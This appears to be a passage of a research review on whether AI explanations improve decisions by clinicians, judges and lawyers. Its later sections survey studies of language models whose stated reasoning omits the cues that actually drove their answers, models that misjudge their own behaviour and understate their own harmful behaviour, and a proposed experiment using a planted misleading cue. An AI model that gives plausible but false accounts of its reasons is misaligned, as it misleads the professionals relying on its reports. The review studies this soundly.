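The dermatologists did better on average with explanations, but individually 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of this variation is chance, since a doctor's score can change from one set of images to the next even if nothing affects her judgement. But other evidence suggests that clinicians do differ in how they respond to explanations.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to use ultrasound images to estimate how far along pregnancies were. They judged 65 images without AI, then with the AI's estimate, then with the estimate and an example-based explanation showing which parts of the scan looked like parts of earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, though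 the second drop could easily be chance (P = 0.6).

The number of estimates that agreed with the AI barely changed on average, from 70% to 73%, but individuals moved in opposite directions:

| Clinician | Agreed with the AI's estimate, without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% |
| 1 | 29% | 37% |
| 4 and 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 97% | 69% |

Changes as large as those of clinicians 0 and 8 over 65 images are unlikely to be due to chance. The same explanations apparently led one clinician to follow the AI almost every time and another to doubt it. In written comments, some participants said the explanations improved their understanding, while others found them very confusing. One reason may be that the AI compared whole regions of a scan in ways that did not match how some clinicians judge a pregnancy by eye.

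Nicolson and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as age, clinical experience or attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit, and found none that did. With only ten participants, though, a correlation has to be about 0.63 or stronger to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who studied AI predictions without explanations and likewise found no clear predictors of which clinicians would respond well.

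Clinicians' ratings of how helpful the explanations were, given after using them, did predict improvement (*r* = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). This is consistent with Nagendran and colleagues' finding, because they compared such ratings with how much explanations influenced people, and an explanation can influence someone without improving her estimates. If the result holds up in larger studies, a hospital could let clinicians try explanations for a while and then switch them off if they don't find them useful.

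### Expertise, difficulty or baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy, meaning how often people are right without AI, best explains the contrast between lay people and physicians in the skin experiments. Advice changes accuracy only when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The lay people were usually right without AI, so they had more to lose from bad advice than to gain from good advice, while the physicians were rarely right without it, so they had almost nothing to lose and a great deal to gain.

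This would also explain why other clinicians did not show the same resistance. In the Michigan trial, clinicians started at 73% accuracy, and a biased model lowered it despite their medical training. The same explanation fits Gaube and colleagues' result if the non-specialists in that study made more mistakes that correct advice could fix.

Expertise and difficulty both affect baseline accuracy, so neither is a fully separate explanation from it. A dermatologist would have identified more of the rashes than the primary care physicians did, and the physicians would have done better on easier ones. The number of possible answers matters separately, because in an open-ended task people can follow wrong advice by switching from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't make them less accurate.

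Baseline accuracy can't explain everything. The same doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study responded differently to text and to heat maps, and the sonographers responded very differently to the same explanations. Expertise probably has its own effect too, since people can't reject a rationale for contradicting medical facts they don't know. The best direct evidence for this effect is the comparison of students with physicians, but its measure can't separate trusting the AI from not knowing the answer. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on its doctors' training to protect them from a convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis, particularly on cases they would usually get right on their own.

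## Do the medical findings carry over to judges and lawyers?

It isn't yet clear whether explanations improve legal decisions, because the studies that showed them to judges did not measure whether the judges decided better. Some medical lessons probably apply in law, such as the danger of persuasive reasons that nobody can check. But courts differ from hospitals in ways that could change an explanation's effect and that make it harder to measure.

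### Why legal decisions are hard to score

Many legal questions have no agreed right answer. The law often asks whether someone behaved reasonably, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) describes that standard as seemingly vague and unpredictable. Suppose ten judges split six to four on whether a shopkeeper took reasonable care over a wet floor. A researcher can't simply mark the four as wrong. If an explanation moves one of them to the majority, that judge may have made a better decision or may just have conformed.

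Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on criminal risk scores partly because bail decisions look easier to evaluate, since defendants either return to court or don't. But nobody learns what detained defendants would have done, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Researchers can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same risk score, because the judge may have detained someone over a courtroom threat that the score ignores.

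Judges also pursue aims other than preventing crime. A judge who jails a low-risk offender may have misjudged the risk, or she may think the offence deserves prison. Recorded outcomes are imperfect too, since many crimes go unreported and arrests depend on how heavily the police patrol an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that count missed court dates.

Reasons also matter differently in law. A doctor's notes don't change whether a tumour is malignant. But American judges must explain criminal sentences so that defendants can detect and challenge errors, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, although nobody can compel a jury to explain its verdict. A judge could therefore include an AI's explanation in her judgment. The explanation might remind her of a factor she had overlooked, or supply a respectable argument for a decision she had reached on other grounds.

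A judgment that cites more factors isn't necessarily a better decision. According to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, American federal courts claim to weigh up to 13 factors when they assess whether a trademark will confuse consumers, but appear to use only two. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) recommends explanations that set out claims, grounds and exceptions, as lawyers do, because people can contest them. Such explanations could help a defendant on appeal even if they didn't help the judge decide, so researchers would need to test the two benefits separately.

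### Risk scores in a real court

The best field evidence concerns advice without added explanations. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court or be arrested again. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or release the defendant on a *signature bond*, which needs no deposit.

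*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the Dane County trial as the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a random half of them.

Random assignment lets researchers compare error rates without knowing what every defendant would have done. Here is an example with invented numbers:

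| Invented cases, 1,000 per group | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, defendant missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, defendant returned | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail, so nobody knows what he would have done on a signature bond | 250 | 250 |

Because chance decided which cases went into each group, both contain about the same number of defendants who would have returned on a signature bond. Call that number *N*. The judge imposed bail unnecessarily on *N* − 600 defendants without the PSA and on *N* − 620 with it. She therefore made 20 fewer mistakes of that kind, whatever *N* is. She also gave 20 fewer signature bonds to people who missed court, so the PSA prevented 40 errors in 1,000 cases. In general,

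change in error rate = change in share released who misbehave − change in share released who behave.

"Released" here means released on a signature bond. The method gives only the difference between the two error rates. It also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge tells a defendant that a computer rated him high-risk and he behaves better as a result, the comparison is invalid.

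The PSA had a small influence on the judge. Her decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she hadn't seen it and 75.5% when she had. She imposed cash bail about equally often without it and with it (25.2% and 25.6%). Her error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The PSA may have helped or harmed a little. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the group sizes, ignoring their statistical adjustments, gives a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. The data are also interim and come from one county, and the researchers present the analysis mainly as an illustration of their method.

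The researchers also estimated how the PSA would have done without the judge. They could calculate only a range of results, because nobody observed what some defendants would have done on a signature bond, but they concluded that the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases.

This weakens one of the medical arguments for explanations. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, persuading doctors to follow GPT-4 might have helped because GPT-4 was more accurate than they were. But this judge would probably have made worse decisions if she had been persuaded to follow the PSA more often. She needed help recognizing which recommendations to reject, and an analysis of her overrides suggested that she did not always reject the right ones.

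The PSA is also fairly close to the readable models Rudin recommends, since it adds up points for nine facts. It did not clearly improve decisions in Dane County, but the trial did not compare it with an opaque model, so it can't show whether readability helped.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most in other courts too, and that judges often override them. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. At least with these tools, ignoring useful advice may therefore be a bigger problem for judges than overreliance, the main worry in medicine.

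Judges' decisions seem to leave room for better advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, a machine-learning algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some improved on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. These judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though the address predicted little. An explanation that listed what a score leaves out might help judges decide when to override it, but none of these studies tested one.

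### Judges and hypothetical defendants

Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to judges, who often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested them on eight American state judges with an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All worked in districts that used the PSA.

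Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud about invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. For each defendant, the judge first saw the PSA's recommendation and made a decision. The judge then saw every change to the defendant's record that would by itself have altered the recommendation, such as one fewer missed court date, and could revise the decision.

At first, the judges mistook these changes for facts. One saw a version with one missed court date instead of two and asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Others couldn't understand how the same man's record had become both better and worse. In a real hearing, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction he doesn't have.

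After the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes and went back to considering the actual defendant. The researchers then gave the second group of four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain counterfactuals, but they still didn't use them in their decisions.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is part of the reason. Lawyers imagine changes to what someone did, such as a driver braking sooner. The PSA's counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's criminal record, which the defendant could no longer alter, to show how the model worked. One judge did find this useful, because if a single change moved the recommendation by several levels, the judge would wonder whether the calculation was sound.

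The result also shows that AI explanations only partly match what the law requires of human decision-makers. Someone appealing a decision may want to know whether it would have been different without a certain factor. A judge making the decision must answer a different question, so an explanation that helps people review a model may be useless to her at the hearing.

The study included only eight judges, recruited through direct requests and referrals. Even in a random sample, eight out of eight would be consistent with a true share as low as 63%. The judges also saw the explanations only after deciding, in one visual format, and what they said aloud may not match what influenced them. The study gives good reason to test whether judges understand an explanation before a court adopts it. But it didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the judges were wrong to ignore the counterfactuals.

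### Bias warnings in a parole experiment

An explanation could also warn people that a model treats some groups unfairly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles were based on the Broward County data. They rebalanced the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending.

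Each participant worked without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against one racial group and which facts contributed to the bias. The advice was simulated and designed to be right half the time, and a random number generator produced the figures in the charts.

| | No AI | Advice | Advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
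| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between male and female candidates | 24.5 points | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 | about 14 |

Accuracy stayed the same, while the gaps between groups shrank. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer, but there may be a simpler reason, based on the last row, which is calculated from the study's design and not reported in the paper. Even an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time will do better on one group by luck, and the fewer decisions they make, the larger that gap tends to be. With four men and four women to judge, the average gap would be about 27 percentage points. The gaps shrank about as much as they would have if people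 had made more decisions.

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the arithmetic makes that hard to accept. A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

The researchers also report that participants' parole denials became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who did reoffend averaged 45.3% without AI, 53.5% with advice and 62.8% with the charts. The first figure is odd given that group's overall accuracy of 60%. Half of the candidates reoffended, so a group that was wrong about most of its denials should have been less than 50% accurate overall. People who denied parole to very few candidates may have pulled the average down, which would happen more often with eight decisions than with 32.

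Even a sound result couldn't show whether a true warning would help people correct a model that really was biased. The charts were random and contained no information about the advice, so any improvement would have to come from something else, such as a reminder to be fair. A simulated explanation can show whether people react to a warning about bias, understand it or find it tiresome. Participants identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and rated the system as less usable with the charts.

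### Confidence without a measured decision

An Italian project came closer to a real legal task. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many businesses could not pay their rent, and some courts reduced it. *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes A.I.A.Co., a prototype that suggests how large the reduction should be. The researchers wrote 600 artificial cases and asked 30 judges for a suitable reduction in each. They trained the model on the 557 answers. Its suggestions were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

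One survey covered 138 people with a legal background, including judges, lawyers and students. Participants read a case and an AI model's suggestion, then rated their confidence in the suggestion before and after seeing a SHAP explanation of the three facts that most influenced it. Judges' confidence rose markedly after the explanation, while some other groups' confidence hardly changed.

This doesn't show that SHAP helped the judges. The survey had no comparison group that gave a second rating without seeing an explanation, and participants did not set a reduction themselves. A judge could have become more confident in a poor suggestion. The judges also rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 4.25 out of 5, although the American judges ignored them when they had a case to decide. The tasks were very different, but asking judges whether they would like an explanation doesn't show how they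 would use it.

The survey could have asked each judge for a reduction before and after she saw the explanation. Researchers could then have checked whether her figure moved toward those of other judges who had considered the same case without AI. This would show whether the explanation made the judges more consistent, though it wouldn't prove that the new figure was right. Under the proposal, the judge would still have to justify her decision in her own written judgment, so the researchers could also have compared the reasons she gave.

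### Language models and linked sources

Lawyers are more likely to use a language model to research a question or review a contract than to predict a crime. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which law students did legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. The work contained more invented material when students used o1-preview, but about the same amount with Vincent AI as without AI.

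The trial compared whole tools, as the trial by Goh and colleagues did in medicine. Vincent AI's links may have helped students catch invented cases, or its retrieval system may have produced fewer of them. The tools also wrote different answers, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the links.

A linked source can be easier to check than most medical explanations. If a model labels a non-compete clause unenforceable and links to a case, a lawyer can confirm that the case exists and that the model's description of the ruling is accurate. This resembles the highlighted encyclopedia sentence in Fok and Weld's example. But the link helps only if the lawyer opens it, and she still has to do her own research to find out whether the case is the best one and whether a later court decided the opposite.

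The medical findings probably carry over to some legal tasks better than others. Explanations may help a lawyer check a quotation but not help a judge check a prediction of reoffending. The experiments with LSAT questions don't settle this, because they tested members of the public on logic problems.

No 2026 experiment seems to have given judges or practising lawyers the same AI advice with and without an explanation, though one could easily go unnoticed because this research is scattered across several disciplines. *JudgmentLens* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that answers questions about complex judgments and helps people understand them, and reports participants' experiences of using it.

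### Ways to measure better legal decisions

Researchers can plant errors in a contract to create a task with known right answers, even when the wider legal question has none. They could plant 12 errors, such as a limit on damages that contradicts an earlier clause. The AI's review might flag eight of them, miss four, and wrongly flag four sound clauses. Researchers would then count how many of the eight correct flags each lawyer accepts, how many of the four missed errors she finds, and how many sound clauses she changes. Keeping these counts separate would show whether explanations make lawyers accept more correct flags but stop looking for errors the AI missed.

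The same method works for citations. The seeded errors should include invented cases, real cases that say the opposite of what the AI claims, and real cases that a higher court has overturned. A lawyer can catch an invented case with a quick search, so a study that used only invented cases would make checking look easier than it is.

Experts can grade memos and draft judgments without knowing who saw an AI explanation. But a lawyer who sees a written explanation can copy it into her memo, which will then look better argued even if she reached the same wrong conclusion. Graders could judge the conclusion before the reasons, and someone else could check the citations. If expert graders can't agree on the right conclusion, researchers should leave that case out of the accuracy score.

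Researchers can still test consistency when cases have no agreed answer. They can give a judge two cases that differ only in something irrelevant, far enough apart that she doesn't notice. Yacoby and colleagues included two defendants who were identical except for name and race. Researchers can also give many judges the same case and measure how much their decisions differ. But judges who all followed the same bad advice would agree perfectly, so some of the cases should include clearly wrong advice, which a useful explanation would help judges reject.

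A court could test explanations in bail decisions by repeating the Dane County design, giving judges the PSA's recommendation in every case and an explanation in a random half. The same subtraction would give the explanation's effect on errors. But by the same rough calculation, detecting a three-point change in errors about missed court dates would take about 9,000 hearings in each group, almost ten times as many as in the interim data.

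## Would explanations help more if they reported the model's real reasons?

A written explanation can either make an argument about the patient or describe how the model reached its answer. An argument can help a doctor even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer, because she can check it against the scan. She can't check a description of the model's reasoning this way, so it helps only if it is true.

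Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray mainly because of a small tag in the corner identifying a hospital with many pneumonia patients. When the doctor asks for its reasons, the model writes that the lower left lung looks cloudy and the edge of the diaphragm is hard to see. This may be a fair argument for pneumonia, but it misstates why the model made the diagnosis. She would have learned from an accurate explanation that the diagnosis had little to do with this patient's lungs.

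The trials of written rationales described so far mostly tested arguments for an answer rather than reports of the model's real reasons. In the skin experiments, GPT-4V justified diagnoses that another model had made, so its rationales couldn't have reported the real reasons for them. Whether real reasons would help more depends on whether models can report them and on how people use the reports.

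### Reasons that models leave out

Early research gave reason to doubt that a model's explanation reports its real reasons. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) examined whether models' step-by-step reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) cites both as evidence that it sometimes doesn't. Chen et al. added hints to questions and found cases where a hint had determined the model's answer but did not appear in its reasoning. A referring doctor's guess in a patient's notes could act as such a hint. If the model repeated the guess without mentioning where it came from, a radiologist who read the reasoning would mistake it for an independent opinion.

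These studies looked at what models mention unprompted. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still be able to report the hint's influence when someone asks directly.

### Planting preferences and asking about them

To tell whether a report is true, researchers need to know the real reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by planting the reasons themselves. They made up 100 characters who each faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five ways, including size and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each character, who preferred whichever option had the higher total:

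total = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅.

Here *w* is the weight on an attribute and *a* is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that values can be compared across attributes. With a weight of +80 on ceiling height and −40 on size, Macbeth would tend to prefer small condos with high ceilings.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished models further) on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated strongly with the planted ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini).

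In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. The models couldn't infer the weights from their choices, which were in other conversations, and couldn't guess them from common sense, because the weights were random. The score was the correlation between the reported and learned weights, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

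| Model being asked | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their existing associations about each character's preferences. The correlations for these new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

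Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another accounts for. By this measure, GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its learned weights before training and 55% afterwards. The researchers point out that the best comparable result for people is a correlation of about 0.80, or 64% of the variation. GPT-4o's figures are averages over many attributes, so even after training, a single report could be wrong about the factor that mattered most.

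The experiment doesn't show that the models introspected. As the researchers acknowledge, the fine-tuning that gave the models a preference may also have trained them to describe it correctly. The experiment also tested only how models weigh a few listed attributes, which is quite different from noticing the influence of a tag in the corner of an image.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already matched the planted preferences well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Further training on choices alone raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.83. Two versions of a model can therefore give similar advice while only one gives true reports about it. Some smaller models learned the choices well, but their reports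 tended to be the opposite of the truth.

The researchers also built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made the right choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. In the accurate models, the components that drove the choices overlapped more with the components that produced the reports (an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the other models). This result so far comes from one artificial task, but if it holds more widely, developers could use the overlap to spot untrustworthy reports without knowing the true reasons.

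### Training models to report what influenced them

Li and colleagues studied a cue closer to the hospital tag. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family, changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

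| Model predicting the effect of removing the hint | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a different model with the same training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 8.9% |

The hint changed the answer in about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. A user who asked it whether the hint had mattered would usually have been told that it hadn't. The trained copy's lead over Llama suggests that a model can learn things about itself more easily than other models can. Still, the trained copy was wrong about one question in six, and Li and colleagues say that anyone using such reports in high-stakes settings must validate them with more rigorous methods.

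Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model could end up describing an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on explanations of their earlier behaviour while also training them to keep behaving in much the same way. Where the old and new versions behaved differently, the models' explanations matched the new version 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judgements about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the training that kept behaviour stable, the explanations matched the old version better.

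This is encouraging for hospitals, because suppliers update their models and a report about last year's version could mislead doctors. But each model in the experiment learned to report on one kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and in a hospital the cue that matters may be one nobody has thought of.

### Evidence that models don't know themselves well

Without special training, models do much worse. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, then asked the model which was better English. If a model were introspecting, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. Although the models usually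 identified the grammatical sentence, the study found no evidence that they did so by introspection.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would do this in different situations. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they made the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did.

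So the models mostly described themselves using general assumptions about how AI systems behave. They also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of a generic AI agent. In a hospital, an untrained model asked about its diagnosis would likewise describe how a competent system would read the X-ray. It would mention cloudy lungs and leave out the tag, whether or not the tag had affected the diagnosis.

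A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explain each answer. Other language models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

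(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score would be about 33%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to have contained something specific to it. However, in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

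Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast their behaviour across many situations, while Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one answer, which is closer to what a doctor needs. But the heart disease profiles contained only facts that looked relevant, such as age and type of chest pain, so an explanation that listed sensible factors had a good chance of being roughly true. The hospital tag is a harder test because the sensible explanation is false in that case.

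Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have been too quick to conclude that models can monitor their internal states. In one of their experiments, models that were supposed to detect tampering with those states often reported it when they had only been given an unusual prompt. They say Plunkett and colleagues used strong controls, but note that the models' reports in that study could still come from stored knowledge rather than live monitoring.

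A stored fact about a model is as useful to a doctor as a live observation of its reasoning if it holds for the patient in front of her. But stored knowledge is probably general, such as "I tend to rely on hospital tags", and she needs to know whether the tag decided this diagnosis. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned, but these are also general tendencies. It describes models' awareness of them without such training as unreliable.

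None of these studies tested whether clinicians or lawyers made better decisions when given a model's report of its own reasons. The readers in the study by Mayne and colleagues were language models, and the other experiments compared reports with the models' behaviour.

### Whether users need the real reasons

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model asked to explain an answer runs again and writes text in the style of an explanation. It has no record of the computation behind the answer, so the text can't describe that computation. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. His example is the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and that he could find it in legal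 databases.

Later experiments have weakened the claim that true self-reports are impossible. The models in *Self-Interpretability* had no written record of their planted weights either, and they still reported them far better than chance. But Sarkar was right to warn against taking a model's account of itself at face value when it hasn't been trained to give one.

He also argues that, whatever models can do, people mostly want help deciding whether the output is correct, how to fix it and whether to trust it. If an AI writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is more useful than explaining how the model produced it. He would have the system state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. He also favours links to sources and other tools for checking.

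This is convincing when the user can test the output herself, as a lawyer can by reading a clause. It is less convincing for a faint shadow that two radiologists might read differently. The doctor then has to decide how much weight the AI's opinion deserves, and learning that it came from a hospital tag would show that it deserves none. In such cases, the real reason gives people the help with decisions that Sarkar says they want. If the model's reasons were good, though, a true report of them would look much like an ordinary argument and might add nothing more.

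### A proposed experiment

Researchers could combine methods from these studies to test whether reporting the model's real reasons helps. The proposal below uses invented cases and numbers.

The researchers would fine-tune a model to rely on a known bad reason. They would then remove the cue from each case and run the model again, as Li and colleagues did with hints. This would show whether the bad reason had caused an error, happened to correct one, or made no difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the researchers should repeat the test and keep the cases where the cue has the same effect each time.

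In the medical version, a hospital tag makes the model more likely to report pneumonia. One patient has hazy lungs because of heart failure, and the tag leads the model to wrongly report pneumonia. In the legal version, the model checks contracts for conflicting clauses, but it passes drafts too easily when the footer names a prestigious law firm. One contract limits a supplier's total liability to $1 million in one clause and $5 million in another, and the model reports no conflict.

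Every participant would see the model's advice. Four of the five groups would also see an explanation:

| Group | X-ray: "Pneumonia" | Contract: "No conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | – | – |
| Rationale by another model | "The haze in the lower lungs fits pneumonia." | "The two limits cover different kinds of loss." |
| Untrained self-report | "The haze in the lower lungs decided my answer." | "The wording of the two limits decided my answer." |
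| Trained self-report | "The hospital tag decided my answer." | "The law firm's name decided my answer." |
| True statement | "The hospital tag decided the model's answer." | "The law firm's name decided the model's answer." |

The trained self-reports in the table assume that the training worked. The researchers would show whatever the model actually wrote, including its mistakes.

The rationale would come from a second model, which would receive the case and the saved answer and argue for that answer without being told about the planted reason. The untrained self-report would come from asking the model itself what had decided its answer. For the trained self-report, the researchers would train a copy of the model to report the influence of other cues, such as the time of a scan or the font of a contract. They would leave the hospital tag and the law firm's name out of this training, because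 a model trained on those cues might just repeat a memorized line. The true statement would report the result of the removal test, including when the cue had made no difference.

All five groups must see the same saved answers from the original model. Li and colleagues made this possible because they left the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy to explain it. The paired models that Atkinson and colleagues built could also be used, if the researchers include only cases where both models in a pair give the same answer.

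Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should measure how often the trained copy correctly reports the planted reason. It may do this poorly, because the published experiments trained models on text and mostly tested them on the kind of cue used in training. If the copy can't report on tags in images, the researchers could put the hospital's name in the patient's written notes instead.

Doctors and lawyers would then judge the cases in a vignette study, and the researchers would tell them about the planted reason afterwards. The study would need hundreds of participants. For the contracts, the researchers would count how many planted conflicts the lawyers find and how many sound clauses they wrongly change.

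### What each view predicts

The three views of explanations imply different results, though their supporters may not have predicted them. The defenders' view implies that people will check the explanations they read, and the sceptics' view implies that explanations will sway them. The third view, that it would be better to change the model or the order of work, implies that most readers will skim explanations and form a general impression of the AI.

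For cases where the planted reason caused an error, the views predict how often people would correct it:

| Group | Defenders | Sceptics | Change the model or the order of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Rarely, with nothing to check | Sometimes | Rarely, after seeing the answer first |
| Rationale by another model | More often than with advice only | Less often | About as often |
| Untrained self-report | More often, if the cited evidence is weak | Less often | About as often |
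| Trained self-report | Much more often | Slightly more often at best | Slightly more often |
| True statement | Most often | Slightly more often at best | More often, but a repaired model would do better |

For cases where the planted reason caused no error and the advice was right, they predict how often people would accept it:

| Group | Defenders | Sceptics | Change the model or the order of work |
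|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Rationale by another model | More often, because it checks out | More often, because it persuades | About as often |
| Untrained self-report | More often | More often | About as often |
| Trained self-report | More often, unless it wrongly blames the cue | Less often whenever it blames the cue | About as often |
| True statement | More often, when it clears the cue | More often, when it clears the cue | About as often |

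Defenders and sceptics make the same prediction about rationales when the advice is right, so only the errors can separate them.

The true statement is a problem for sceptics because it might help doctors. Some sceptics would expect doctors to decide that the tag doesn't matter, perhaps by assuming that the model knows something about that hospital. Others could accept that the statement would help, since people can be persuaded by a sentence that casts doubt on advice just as they can by one that supports it. These sceptics would expect doctors to reject the advice whenever the report cited the tag, even if the lungs clearly showed pneumonia.

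### Why the true statement sets a ceiling

A trained self-report can at best give the doctor the same information as the true statement. If doctors do no better with the true statement than with advice alone, even a perfectly accurate self-report couldn't help them with this flaw. The researchers could therefore test those two groups first, and train a model to report on itself only if the true statement helps.

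The Michigan trial is a discouraging precedent. Its heat maps showed what the biased model was using, yet clinicians recovered little of their lost accuracy. However, a plain sentence about a tag leaves less to interpret than a heat map over bones.

The ceiling applies only to the benefit of knowing this reason, in this wording and with these readers. Doctors who had practised with such statements might use them better. A rationale could also help more than the true statement does, because it points to evidence in the X-ray.

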